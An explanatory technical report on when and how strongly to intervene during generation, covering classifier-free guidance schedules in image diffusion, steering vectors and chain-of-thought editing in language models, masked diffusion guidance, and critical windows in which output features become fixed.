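# When and how strongly to intervene while a generative model is running

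## What does it mean to intervene while a model is still generating?

Generative models are programs that produce new images, text, sound or video after training on large collections of examples. Most of them work in many small steps. An image model starts from random noise and cleans it up a little at a time, and a chatbot writes its answer one word or piece of a word at a time. Between steps, the computer's memory holds the unfinished output and the numbers the model has computed from it, and a person can change either. In this report, an *intervention* is a deliberate change to the model's computation or partial output during generation that leaves the trained weights unchanged.

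Intervening during generation is appealing mostly for practical reasons. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, while an intervention takes effect immediately and can be switched off. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) mentions reducing toxic language, adjusting emotional tone and enforcing a style as typical aims. Which steps to change, and by how much, depends on how the model generates.

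### Image diffusion

To train an image diffusion model, engineers take real pictures and add random noise in small steps until no trace of the picture remains. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes the usual method, in which each step multiplies the current image by √(1 − β) and adds fresh noise scaled by √β, where β is a small number. With β = 0.02, one step shrinks the pixel values by 1 per cent and adds noise scaled by 0.14. After 500 such steps, the original picture's weight is below 1 per cent. A neural network learns to reverse this process at every *noise level*, from an almost clean image to pure static.

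Generation runs the other way. The program draws an image of pure noise and then repeats a short loop:

1. The network takes the noisy image, the noise level and the user's prompt, and predicts the noise. That amounts to predicting the finished picture, since removing the predicted noise leaves a clean image.
2. The program draws a new, slightly less noisy image that fits both the current one and the predicted picture. (*Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) showed that the standard method, usually written in terms of noise, is equivalent to this.)
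3. The new image goes back into the network.

Diffusion models form coarse structure first and fine detail later (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). The number of steps varies widely between models. *InverFill* (2026) gives dozens to hundreds of network evaluations for ordinary models and four to eight steps for "distilled" ones, which are trained to imitate a slower model. In the experiments of *Rethinking What to Cache in Few-Step Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the image model FLUX.1-dev ran for 50 steps and its faster variant, FLUX.1-schnell, ran for four. An intervention at step 3 therefore comes near the start of generation in FLUX.1-dev, but in FLUX.1-schnell the picture is almost done by then.

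We can intervene at several points in the loop. The most familiar intervention, *guidance*, pushes the prediction in step 1 further towards the prompt than the network would by itself. We can also overwrite part of the noisy image, for instance to keep a photograph's background while repainting the rest, or change the numbers inside the network. In each case the altered image becomes the input to the next round, so the earlier we make a change, the more rounds it has to grow or fade.

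### Writing one token at a time

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce a sequence one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from the ones before. Dieleman (2026) points out in *Continuous diffusion language models* that there are other ways to generate text in steps.

Inside such a model, every token has its own vector, a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

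A person can change the residual stream at any layer and any token. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a change at the tenth token cannot affect the first nine. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes two ways it can affect everything after. Later tokens attend to the altered vector, and if the alteration changes which word the model outputs, that word becomes part of the context. In one example, Zhu and Zhu altered the residual stream at only the last token of a request for drug-synthesis instructions. The model began its reply with "Sorry" and continued to refuse without further intervention. Their experiments do not separate the two effects.

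The other place to intervene is the text itself. Many current models write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that precedes the answer. It consists of ordinary tokens, so anyone who controls the program can stop it partway, delete or rewrite a sentence, and let the model continue from the edited text. Suppose a model has written "17 × 6 = 102", and a researcher changes 102 to 112 and restarts generation from there. The model computes its next token exactly as it would if it had written 112 itself, because the calculation includes no label for who wrote each token.

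Inserted text is *on-policy* if the model would plausibly have written it itself at that point, and *off-policy* if not. A light rewording of the model's own sentence is usually on-policy, and a paragraph in another model's style probably isn't. However odd the inserted words are, the network still computes every vector from real tokens, while adding numbers directly to the residual stream can produce a vector that no text would produce.

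### Filling in a block of text in parallel

Diffusion language models apply the noise-removal idea to words. In the common masked version, as *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) describes it, generation starts from a sequence in which every token is a placeholder called a mask. At each step the model predicts a token for every masked position at once. The program keeps some of these predictions, masks the others again and repeats. Each position is either masked or filled, and the program cannot correct a mistake in a position it has already filled. These models are no longer limited to small experiments. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a masked model with 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch.

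DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, starts from a block of 256 random tokens instead of masks. It refines the whole block in about 12 passes on average, and at most 48, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). On each pass, it keeps its high-confidence predictions and replaces the rest with new random tokens, according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026).

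Text diffusion models are attractive for interventions because they give access to the whole text at every step. One can write a word into the middle of a paragraph before the beginning exists and let the model generate the rest around it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that generation in any order makes for clean interventions. How long the inserted word lasts may depend on the model. In a masked diffusion model, a filled position stays filled, whereas a model like DiffusionGemma could replace the word with a random one if it assigns the word a low probability. One can also intervene on the residual stream. DiffusionGemma has 30 layers, so 256 positions and 12 passes give about 92,000 combinations of layer, position and pass for a single block.

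### Steering vectors

The usual way to change a residual stream is to add a fixed direction to it. Eshraghi and colleagues use a form that covers most methods (with a slight change of letters):

h′ = h + m·a·v

Here h is the vector of one token at one layer, and h′ is the vector that replaces it. The *steering vector* v is a direction, scaled to length 1, that makes some behaviour more or less likely. The strength a sets how far h moves along v, and a negative a moves it in the opposite direction. The switch m is 1 at positions where the intervention acts and 0 everywhere else.

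*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) called the *difference of means* the most widely used method for finding v. Researchers run two contrasting sets of examples through the model, record the vectors at one layer, average the vectors for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose a model represents each token with only two numbers. Two polite sentences give the vectors (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two rude ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). With m = 1 and a = 2, a token with h = (2, 1) moves to (3.2, 2.6), somewhat closer to the polite examples. With a = 5, it moves by the full distance between the two averages. With a = 20, it lands at (14, 17), far beyond any polite sentence in the data. Such a state is *off-distribution*, meaning the model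 would rarely or never reach it when running normally.

The subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets. If the polite sentences are also about business, v will partly mean "business". *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests for this by planting an unrelated topic in the data and checking how closely the steering vector lines up with it.

Directions can also come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained to rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. Eshraghi and colleagues select the features that are more active on text with the target behaviour than on neutral text, add up their directions and rescale the sum to length 1. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy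 and Gangadharaiah (2026) do something similar in diffusion language models, changing the selected features themselves at each denoising step.

### When, where and how strongly

Methods that share this formula can still differ in how they build v and where they add it. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises it, Activation Addition, an early method, builds v from one pair of prompts and adds it at one token. Contrastive Activation Addition, another early method, averages over many pairs and adds the result at every token the model generates. If the second method works better on some task, the reason could be a better direction or the hundreds of extra tokens at which it is added.

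*Timing* is the choice of denoising steps, token positions or points in a chain of thought at which an intervention acts. *Location* is the choice of layer or part of an image. The two are easy to confuse in an autoregressive model, because a token's position in the text also determines when the model writes it. They are separate in a diffusion language model, where every position is present at every step, so one can steer the fifth word early in generation, late or throughout.

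Intervention strengths from different papers are not directly comparable because papers define strength differently. Some researchers scale v to length 1 before multiplying it by the strength. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) multiplies the raw difference of means by the strength, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* sets the strength as a fraction of the length of each token's activation. In the example above, a strength of 0.5 would move h by 0.5 under the first convention, by 2.5 under the second and by about 1.1 under the third.

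The *dose* is the total amount of intervention over all the points where it acts, as distinct from the strength at any one point. A *schedule* spreads the dose by setting the strength at each step. Zhou and colleagues separate the two by multiplying an overall strength by a weight between 0 and 1 for each denoising step. Over five steps, strengths of 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and of 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and of 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 all add up to 10, so if one schedule works better, timing is the likely explanation. Comparing 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 with 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 also changes the dose, from 25 to 10, so we can learn little from the result about whether fading out helps.

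### Two meanings of "hard"

Researchers call an intervention "hard" in two unrelated senses. They may mean that it changes a state by a large amount, or that its schedule switches on or off abruptly instead of rising and falling smoothly. In this report, *hard intervention* has the first meaning, an intervention that replaces a state outright or moves it a long way at once, like the jump to (14, 17).

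A schedule can be abrupt or smooth whether the intervention is weak or strong. The switch m in the steering formula takes only the values 0 and 1, so a method that steers some tokens and not others has an abrupt schedule even when the strength a is tiny. A strength that climbs slowly from 0 to 20 over a hundred tokens has a smooth schedule but still ends in an extreme state. *Gradual blending* means moving a state part of the way towards a target, in small amounts, over several steps or across a soft boundary. When a study finds that blending beats a sudden large change, the smoothness may have helped, or the blended version may just never have moved the state as far.

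### Measuring the effect and the damage

A strong enough intervention will often produce the wanted behaviour but make the text worse, so a *behaviour score* alone is a poor guide to control. This score usually comes from a separate classifier, such as one that rates toxicity. Studies of text also measure the damage in several ways. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. A value of 23 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to choosing among 23 equally likely tokens. Other measures count repeated phrases, or use a second language model to judge which of two answers is better or more fluent. *Benchmark accuracy* measures how well the model can still solve problems. For images, the corresponding problems are lower realism and less variety.

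These measures can give different results. Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, away from toxic language and then gave it ordinary instructions. Steering every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2, and two judge models preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one only 43 and 45 per cent of the time. When the researchers used a written safety instruction instead of steering, perplexity rose only to 23.5, but the judges' preference was about as low, at 42 and 46 per cent, a loss that perplexity alone would not have shown. Judge preference can also mislead, because an intervention that does very little will look harmless. When the researchers steered only the fifth of tokens where the model was least certain, one judge preferred the steered answer in 59 per cent of comparisons, but the effect on behaviour was among the weakest in the study.

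A model can also lose ability while still writing fluently, so Zhu and Zhu pair each behaviour score with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. To compare steering durations, they considered only strengths that kept at least 80 per cent of the unsteered model's capability score, then chose the one with the best control for each duration. A limit of 95 per cent might have favoured weaker settings.

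## Why does guidance help image diffusion models at some noise levels and harm them at others?

Left to its own predictions, an image diffusion model tends to produce soft, poorly defined pictures. Nearly all large image generators therefore rely on guidance, in a form called *classifier-free guidance*. Ho and Salimans introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They trained one network on labelled pictures but hid the label in a random fraction of cases. The network thus learned to make a conditional prediction, which uses the label, and an unconditional one, which ignores it. During generation, the program runs the network both ways at every step and combines the results:

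guided prediction = w × conditional prediction + (1 − w) × unconditional prediction

The *guidance weight* w sets the strength of guidance. At w = 1, the unconditional prediction drops out and the model runs normally. Above 1, the unconditional prediction has a negative coefficient, which pushes the result past the conditional prediction. Suppose a pixel's brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the network predicts 0.5 with the prompt and 0.4 without it. A weight of 2 gives 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.6. A weight of 9 gives 9 × 0.5 − 8 × 0.4 = 1.3, which is above the maximum brightness.

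### Measuring quality and variety together

Strong guidance makes each picture crisper but also makes the pictures more alike. Researchers usually measure both effects together with the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), where lower is better. They pass thousands of real and generated images through an image-recognition network, record the features it computes, and compare the average and spread of the two sets. With only one feature, FID would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, FID would be 0.25, even if every generated image looked perfect.

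Ho and Salimans tested different guidance weights on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes. (Their weights are one lower than those given here because they count only the extra push.) At a resolution of 128 × 128, FID was 7.27 without guidance, 2.43 at w = 1.3 and 21.53 at w = 5. The Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images easily, rose from 82 to 158 to 421 over the same settings. Strong guidance made individual images more recognisable but made the generated set as a whole less like real photographs.

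### The guidance interval

Ho and Salimans used the same weight at every step. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) showed that this was a poor choice. Its first example was a toy case in which each "image" was a single number and exact formulas replaced the neural network. The condition allowed two separate clusters of values, or modes. With w = 6 throughout, guidance pushed the samples far outside the normal range while the noise was still high, and one of the two modes received almost no samples. Switching guidance off at high noise restored both modes, while switching it off at low noise changed little.

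Guidance could only do harm in this example, because the predictions were already exact. Real networks make mistakes, and *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (Zhao and Schwing, 2025) suggests that guidance steers samples away from the regions where those mistakes are worst. In the paper's one-dimensional experiments, with one class near −1 and another near +1, larger guidance weights bent the samples' paths away from the midpoint, where the classes mix. Networks learn such mixed regions badly, so avoiding them makes the output clearer.

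Kynkäänniemi and colleagues looked for the best range for a real model by searching over the guidance weight and the noise levels at which guidance starts and stops. They used EDM2-XXL, a large model that generates in 32 steps, on ImageNet at 512 × 512. With constant guidance, the best weight was 1.2 and FID was 1.81, the record at the time. With guidance on only 6 of the 32 steps, the best weight rose to 2.0 and FID fell to 1.40. Their formula for spacing the noise levels puts those at steps 18 to 23, just past the halfway point.

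Total guidance, measured by adding up w − 1 over all the steps, was nearly the same in both cases. Constant guidance gives 32 × 0.2 = 6.4, and the interval gives 6 × 1.0 = 6.0. The improvement therefore came mainly from timing. Most of the gain was in variety, as the generated images covered more of the range of real ones with little loss of realism. The interval also saves time, because the program needs the unconditional prediction only where guidance is on.

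The team then tried fading guidance in and out at the ends of the interval, but none of the smooth versions beat a plain on/off switch. They also switched guidance on or off at one step at a time to measure each step's importance. These tests consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that it builds up over several consecutive steps. Testing each high-noise step separately could therefore make guidance look safe at all of them.

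The best range varied with the model and the quality measure. When the researchers replaced FID with a similar score that uses features from DINOv2, a newer image-analysis network, the best range for EDM2-XXL moved to higher noise and the best weight rose to 2.9. For Stable Diffusion XL (SD-XL), an open text-to-image model, they chose the range by eye and guided half the steps at w = 16. Starting guidance too early gave simplified layouts and garish colours, and starting it too late gave cluttered pictures.

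### Why the result depends on the whole path

At any one noise level, let p be the probability of a noisy image given the prompt, and q its probability without the prompt. The guided prediction points towards images that are likely under p^w × q^(1−w), a sharpened version of p that favours images typical of the prompt. Contrary to a common assumption, a guided model generally does not draw its finished images from this sharpened distribution, because each step starts wherever the earlier steps left the sample.

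Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived what the model samples from instead, for generation that adds no fresh randomness along the way. In simplified notation:

final probability of x = (1/Z) × p(x) × exp(−½ ∫ β(t) · (w(t) − 1) · G(t) dt)

The integral adds up contributions along the path that ends at image x, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each contribution is the product of three quantities: the rate β(t) at which the training process adds noise at time t, the extra guidance w(t) − 1 at that time, and G(t), which depends on how the conditional and unconditional distributions differ at that point on the path. Two images that are equally likely without guidance can have different probabilities with it because they formed along different paths.

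A constant weight has different effects at different noise levels because the formula multiplies w − 1 by β, which in a standard setup rises from 0.1 near the clean image to 20 near pure noise. With w = 3, the product β(w − 1) is 0.2 at the clean end and 40 at the noisy end, about 200 times larger. The true imbalance could be larger or smaller, since G also changes along the path.

Jiang and Ma propose a schedule to correct this:

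w(t) = 1 + C · (w̄ − 1) · (1 − ᾱ) · √ᾱ / β

Here w̄ is the nominal weight, and C keeps the dose equal to that of constant guidance. ᾱ measures how much of the picture is left under the noise, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. Dividing by β evens out the contributions. Multiplying by √ᾱ reduces guidance further at high noise, where the sample contains too little of the picture for the prompt to give much information about it. The factor (1 − ᾱ) reduces guidance near the end, because small errors in the network's predictions have large effects at very low noise.

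Only the division by β comes directly from the formula. Without the factor (1 − ᾱ), guidance would be strongest at the very end of generation, so the theory supports weak guidance more firmly at high noise than at low noise. Even with all three corrections, guidance peaks late in generation, a little over a fifth of the way from the clean image to pure noise for the values of β above.

To check the formula, Jiang and Ma placed ten points on a circle and made four neighbouring points twice as likely as the rest. A perfect sampler would produce those four equally often. With constant guidance at w = 9, the rarest of the four appeared 0.099 times as often as the most common, compared with 0.808 times under a time-varying schedule of the same dose. They left out the factor (1 − ᾱ) because the predictions in this test were exact. The predicted frequencies matched 200,000 samples to within about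 2 per cent.

### How early guidance removes variety

*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) describes the loss of variety as a sequence of events. In its mathematical model, the pictures that fit a prompt form several clusters of different sizes.

At high noise the clusters blur together, and the prediction reflects only their average. Guidance then pulls every sample towards a point w times as far out as that average. As the noise falls and the clusters separate, each sample moves towards one of them, depending on where it already is. Guidance speeds up this movement without changing which cluster each starting point leads to. Jin and colleagues proved, for two clusters, that some region always leads to the smaller one, however large w is. But by the time the clusters separate, early guidance has moved most samples out of that region.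 At low noise, guidance pulls each sample towards the centre of its own cluster, which removes small differences between images.

They tested both kinds of loss on a text-to-image model. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong early guidance produced mostly rooms with large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance produced more varied layouts. To study the late steps, they generated images from identical noise, added small random changes partway through, and continued with either a low or high guidance weight. The mean squared difference between the finished images was 0.0103 with the low weight and 0.0025 with the high weight. This comparison used only one prompt, a futuristic city, so the size of the effect may differ for other prompts.

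### Letting an optimiser choose the schedule

People designed all the schedules described so far. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Bu, 2026) instead uses a program to choose a separate weight for each step. The program's objective rewards images that fit the prompt or class and penalises departures from the overall distribution of real images. The program starts with w = 1 at every step, generates a batch of images, and proposes a change to each weight. It then generates another batch with the new weights and keeps them only if the objective improves. Fifteen rounds took about 15 minutes on one GPU.

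On both ImageNet-512 and SD-XL, the learned guidance weights stayed close to 1 at high noise levels and rose at middle ones. They also remained high at some low-noise steps that received no guidance under the 2024 interval.

Chen and colleagues also applied guidance in one range at a time. High-noise guidance changed the layout most. Middle-noise guidance made the subject clearer while keeping more of the original composition, and low-noise guidance altered only local details. The ranges contained different numbers of steps, so they received different amounts of guidance. That alone cannot explain the result, because in SD-XL the high-noise range had 13 steps and the middle range had 20, yet high-noise guidance still changed the layout more. The evidence is a small set of example images, not a measured score.

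In one example of this damage, the prompt was "a photo of four cups" and the guidance weight was held constant at 9. While the image was still very noisy, the model turned a vague dark patch into the beginnings of a fifth cup. The remaining steps sharpened it, and the finished picture had five cups. With the learned schedule, the patch stayed vague for longer and then faded, leaving four cups.

Chen and colleagues compared guidance schedules with the same average weight on ImageNet-512. β-CFG is an earlier schedule in which guidance rises and then falls smoothly. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones.

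| Schedule | FID, average weight 1.2 | FID, average weight 2 | Recall, average weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.83 | 5.54 | 0.704 |
| β-CFG | 1.74 | 5.55 | 0.706 |
| Interval | 1.41 | 3.53 | 0.736 |
| Learned | 1.45 | 2.38 | 0.769 |

At an average weight of 1.2, the interval and the learned schedule perform almost equally well. At an average of 2, all four schedules do worse, but the learned one declines much less than the others. A learned schedule is therefore most useful to someone who wants strong guidance for other reasons, such as closer agreement with the label.

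### Masked diffusion

In masked diffusion, where the model fills in hidden tokens instead of removing noise, guidance changes the probability of each candidate token. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (Rojas, Lai and colleagues, 2025) found that an earlier form of this guidance also unintentionally changed how fast the model fills in tokens. Suppose the model must choose between two tokens, whose probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 with the prompt and 0.3 and 0.7 without it. At w = 2, guidance squares each conditional probability and divides by the unconditional one, which gives 1.20 and 0.23. These add up to 1.43 instead of 1. The earlier form multiplied the unmasking rate by this sum, so the model would fill positions 1.43 times as fast as intended.

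They fix this by dividing both values by their sum, which turns them into probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16 and restores the normal speed. This one-line code change improved FID on ImageNet. In LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked language model, it raised accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics problems at every guidance strength they tried.

Rojas and colleagues then derived the exact effect of changing the guidance weight during generation in a two-token case. If the model fills one token early and the other late, the result mostly resembles what the later weight would produce. They concluded that guidance should be weak at first and strong in the middle and at the end. Tests with 10,000 ImageNet images supported this, as rising schedules improved FID and falling ones made it worse.

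A gradual rise in the guidance weight also did better than a sudden one, whereas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had found no benefit from smooth weights. Besides using different types of model, the two tests used different weights when guidance was off. In Rojas and colleagues' formulas, the weight is 0 before the sudden switch, so the model ignores the class until then, while outside Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' 2024 interval the weight was 1, so the model still used the class normally. The gradual and sudden schedules also applied different total amounts of guidance. The masked-diffusion result is therefore weak evidence that smoothness itself helps.

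### Is guidance useful at low noise?

All five studies of timing favour weak guidance at the start of generation, based on toy models, exact formulas, grid searches and automatic optimisation. They disagree about how strong guidance should be at the end. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that low-noise guidance made almost no difference to FID, so they switched it off to save time. Jin and colleagues consider strong late guidance harmful because it erases small differences. Jiang and Ma argue that constant guidance gives the low-noise steps too little weight and can leave details unfinished, though their own schedule fades out at the very end. Chen and colleagues' optimiser kept guidance on at some low-noise steps, and Rojas and colleagues recommend keeping it strong to the end.

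Some of this disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. FID compares the average and spread of thousands of images, so it could easily miss a loss of small differences between near-identical ones. Masked diffusion also differs from ordinary image diffusion because guidance can still change which token fills a masked position near the end, when an ordinary image already has its layout and only details remain. For ordinary image models, the choice of guidance matters much less at low noise than at high noise.

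### Interval guidance in 2026

Interval guidance is still a strong method on ImageNet. *Opening the Black Box of Classifier-Free Guidance via Information Bottleneck* (October 2026) lists it with an FID of 1.42 for SiT-XL/2 at 256 × 256. That version turns guidance off only for the noisiest 30 per cent of the time scale and keeps it on from there until the image is finished. The paper's own method reaches 2.06, but on a different model, DiT-XL/2, so the two scores do not show which method is better.

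For text-to-image models, the results are mixed. Chen and colleagues tested SD-XL on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. At an average guidance weight of 7, the interval schedule had the worst FID of the four schedules (25.51, against 24.69 for the learned schedule) and the weakest match to the prompt, but it produced the most varied images for each prompt. The differences are small, and Chen and colleagues did not report error bars.

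Jiang and Ma found larger differences on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with only eight denoising steps. They computed FID from just 1,000 images, which raises the values, so these scores are not comparable with those above. At a nominal weight of 7, constant guidance scored 67.7, their own schedule 67.9 and the interval 70.8. At a weight of 23, the scores were 82.3, 74.5 and 110.9 respectively. Their schedule degrades much less at high weights, but its FID was never lower than the best FID from constant guidance.

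The interval did much better in Jin and colleagues' tests. At a weight of 9 and ten steps, its FID was 28.4, compared with 39.0 for constant guidance and 30.3 for their own schedule, which starts low, peaks in the middle and ends low. On ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, their schedule scored highest at 0.93, followed by the interval at 0.72 and constant guidance at 0.22. A difference in dose may explain why the interval did worse in Jiang and Ma's study. Jiang and Ma raised the weight inside the interval to keep the dose equal, so a nominal weight of 23 became about 38 at the guided steps. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the interval images had much less saturated colours than those from constant guidance, which suggests a smaller dose.

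The effect of guidance also depends on how a model represents images. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) compared models that generate different kinds of image features in an autoregressive order, not by noise level alone. For the compressed images that Stable Diffusion uses, guidance that grew stronger at later steps lowered FID from 15.98 to 3.19. For features from MAE, an image-analysis network, guidance from the beginning of generation lowered FID from 28.00 to 12.69. For DINOv2 features, both schedules made FID worse than using no guidance.

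## When does a feature of the output become fixed?

Strong guidance at high noise removes variety because some features, such as the layout of a room, become fixed early and later steps rarely change them. Researchers use the term *critical window* for the short stretch of generation in which a feature becomes fixed.

An example with single numbers in place of images shows how windows arise. Suppose the training data form two equally large clusters, one around −10 and one around +10, each with a standard deviation of 1. If we take a number from one of them and add random noise with a standard deviation of 30, the best way to guess its cluster is by the sign of the result. That guess is right about 63 per cent of the time. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the guess is right over 99.9 per cent of the time.

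Generation passes through the same noise levels in the opposite direction. Many samplers add a little noise at every step, so restarting one from the same half-finished sample can give different results. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) shows that for a perfect model, the chance of ending in a particular cluster equals the probability that a noisy training example with the same value came from that cluster. A sample at 5 therefore has a 53 per cent chance of ending near +10 if the noise level is 30 and a 99.995 per cent chance if it is 3, so the choice of cluster happens between those two levels.

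Now suppose that each cluster is a pair of much narrower ones, so that the group around +10 consists of one at 9 and one at 11. Noise of 3 leaves almost no doubt about the sign but still hides most of the difference between 9 and 11. The choice between 9 and 11 has its own later window, when the noise has fallen well below 3. In an image model, the first choice might be between animals and vehicles and the second between cats and dogs.

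Some samplers add no fresh noise, so the starting noise determines the whole picture. Windows are still meaningful for these models because we can ask how much of a finished picture we must erase before a feature can change.

### Two theorems

Li and Chen (2024) proved a theorem about that question in *Critical windows*. Suppose noise is added to a picture of a brown cat and the model then removes it. After a little noise, the result is still a brown cat, and after a lot, it could be anything. In between, there may be a range of noise levels where the result is always a cat but can be any colour.

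The lower end of this range is the noise level at which noisy brown cats become nearly indistinguishable from noisy cats in general. The upper end is the highest noise level at which noisy cats remain almost perfectly distinguishable from everything else. Li and Chen proved that pictures regenerated from a level between the two have nearly the same distribution as pictures of cats in general. For bell-shaped clusters of equal width, the lower end depends mainly on the largest distance between a brown-cat cluster and any other cat cluster, and the upper end on the smallest distance between a cat cluster and a non-cat cluster. If some cats differ more from each other than from dogs, the range may not exist.

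The proof needs several assumptions:

- The data are a mixture of components, each with a single peak and tails that thin out at least as fast as those of a bell curve ("strongly log-concave").
- The gradient of each component's log-probability changes smoothly from place to place.
- Extreme values are rare enough that certain averages stay finite, including the average size of one component's gradient on samples from another.
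- The network's predictions are perfect, and generation runs continuously instead of in steps.

The bound on the error grows with the number of components and usually with the number of dimensions, so it is of little use as a numerical guarantee for real images. But in a test with four clusters, at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100, the formulas correctly predicted how much noise would let samples cross to the neighbouring cluster and how much would let them reach all four.

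A year later, Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, removed most of these assumptions. Their theorem covers any generator that reverses a gradual loss of information, provided each step of the loss depends only on the current state. Adding noise to an image qualifies, and so does deleting the last token of a text. They measure the distance between two distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose that after some amount of erasure, brown cats are within ε of cats in general, and cats are at least 1 − ε² from everything else. Then:

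distance from regenerated samples to cats in general ≤ ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

W is the number of non-cats the model produces for every cat. With ε = 0.01 and W = 9, the distance is at most 0.07. The number of pixels and the shape of the clusters do not appear in the formula.

The proof has two steps. First, once erasure has made brown cats nearly indistinguishable from other cats, running the same model on both cannot make them more different. Second, the erased cats still differ from everything else, so the model almost always turns them back into cats.

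Li and Chen used the term "critical window" for the whole range that gives only cats. The 2025 paper uses it for the transition between two such ranges, where a feature becomes fixed. For the clusters at −10 and +10, its formula puts the centre of the window at a noise level of about 10.

In text, the window in which a feature becomes fixed can be as short as one token. Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to fill in five blanks with two options each, such as "The (Pirate/Ninja) jumped across the ship". They cut the completed text at different points and had the model regenerate the rest. The chance of getting the same choices jumped exactly where the text first revealed one, such as at the "P" of "Pirate".

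Other windows in text are longer. In another of their examples, solving a maths problem is a random walk, and a strong solver steps towards the solution slightly more often than a weak one. Halving that difference makes the window about four times as long, because it takes more steps to tell the two solvers apart.

### What regeneration shows about images

The same procedure works as an experiment in which one erases part of a finished output, regenerates it many times, and records which features survive. For text, erasing means cutting off the end. *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap* (2026) describes a variant in which two generations stay coupled up to a chosen step and then continue independently. The more alike the finished images are, the more of their features were fixed by that step. The idea also applies to diffusion language models, and *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations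 among diffusion language models* (2026) gives an algorithm for locating the critical window in them.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, ran the test on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each class, and used the layers of an image classifier to compare the original and regenerated pictures. At about half of the full noising time, the similarity of the classifier's final outputs fell sharply, which means that the class had changed.

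Li and Chen studied when individual features become fixed in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 250 pictures of a car in 500 steps, added noise, regenerated them, and labelled the results with CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. The share of pictures with the original background fell by 25 per cent between 480 and 490 steps of noise. Car size changed between 470 and 490 steps, and colour between 450 and 470, though less sharply. The background therefore settled 10 to 20 steps into generation, and the colour 30 to 50 steps in. In a second test, with 200 portraits of laboratory technicians generated in 100 steps, agreement on the person's apparent gender fell from over 80 per cent to roughly 50 per cent between 80 and 84 steps of noise.

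Khilar's experiment is the most direct because it restarts generation from saved half-finished images. Khilar paused 320 generations at 12 noise levels and restarted each one 12 times from every level, which gave 46,080 finished images. The model was EDM, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. A feature counted as settled at a noise level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts agreed with the original result at that level and at every lower one. Whether the image showed a vehicle or an animal settled at a median noise level of 2.4, and the exact class settled at 1.1.

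These results fit the usual description of image generation as coarse to fine, if "coarse" means spread over a large part of the picture. In *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026) compared the prompt "A wooden chair" with versions that added one detail. At each noise level in Stable Diffusion 1.5, they estimated the remaining uncertainty about which of the two prompts a sample came from. Blue walls and a black-and-white style settled early, and a window or a cat settled later. Colour settled early in this test but late in the car test, probably because walls fill more of the picture than a car does.

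Some details can also settle before the class does. When Sclocchi and colleagues added enough noise to change the class, small features of the original often survived in the new picture. A dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights. Past the transition, the two pictures were most similar in the early layers of the classifier, which respond to local detail. *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026) repeated the noising and regeneration up to 100 times per image. At low noise, the later layers stayed similar to the original for longest, while at high noise all layers changed quickly and their order shifted.

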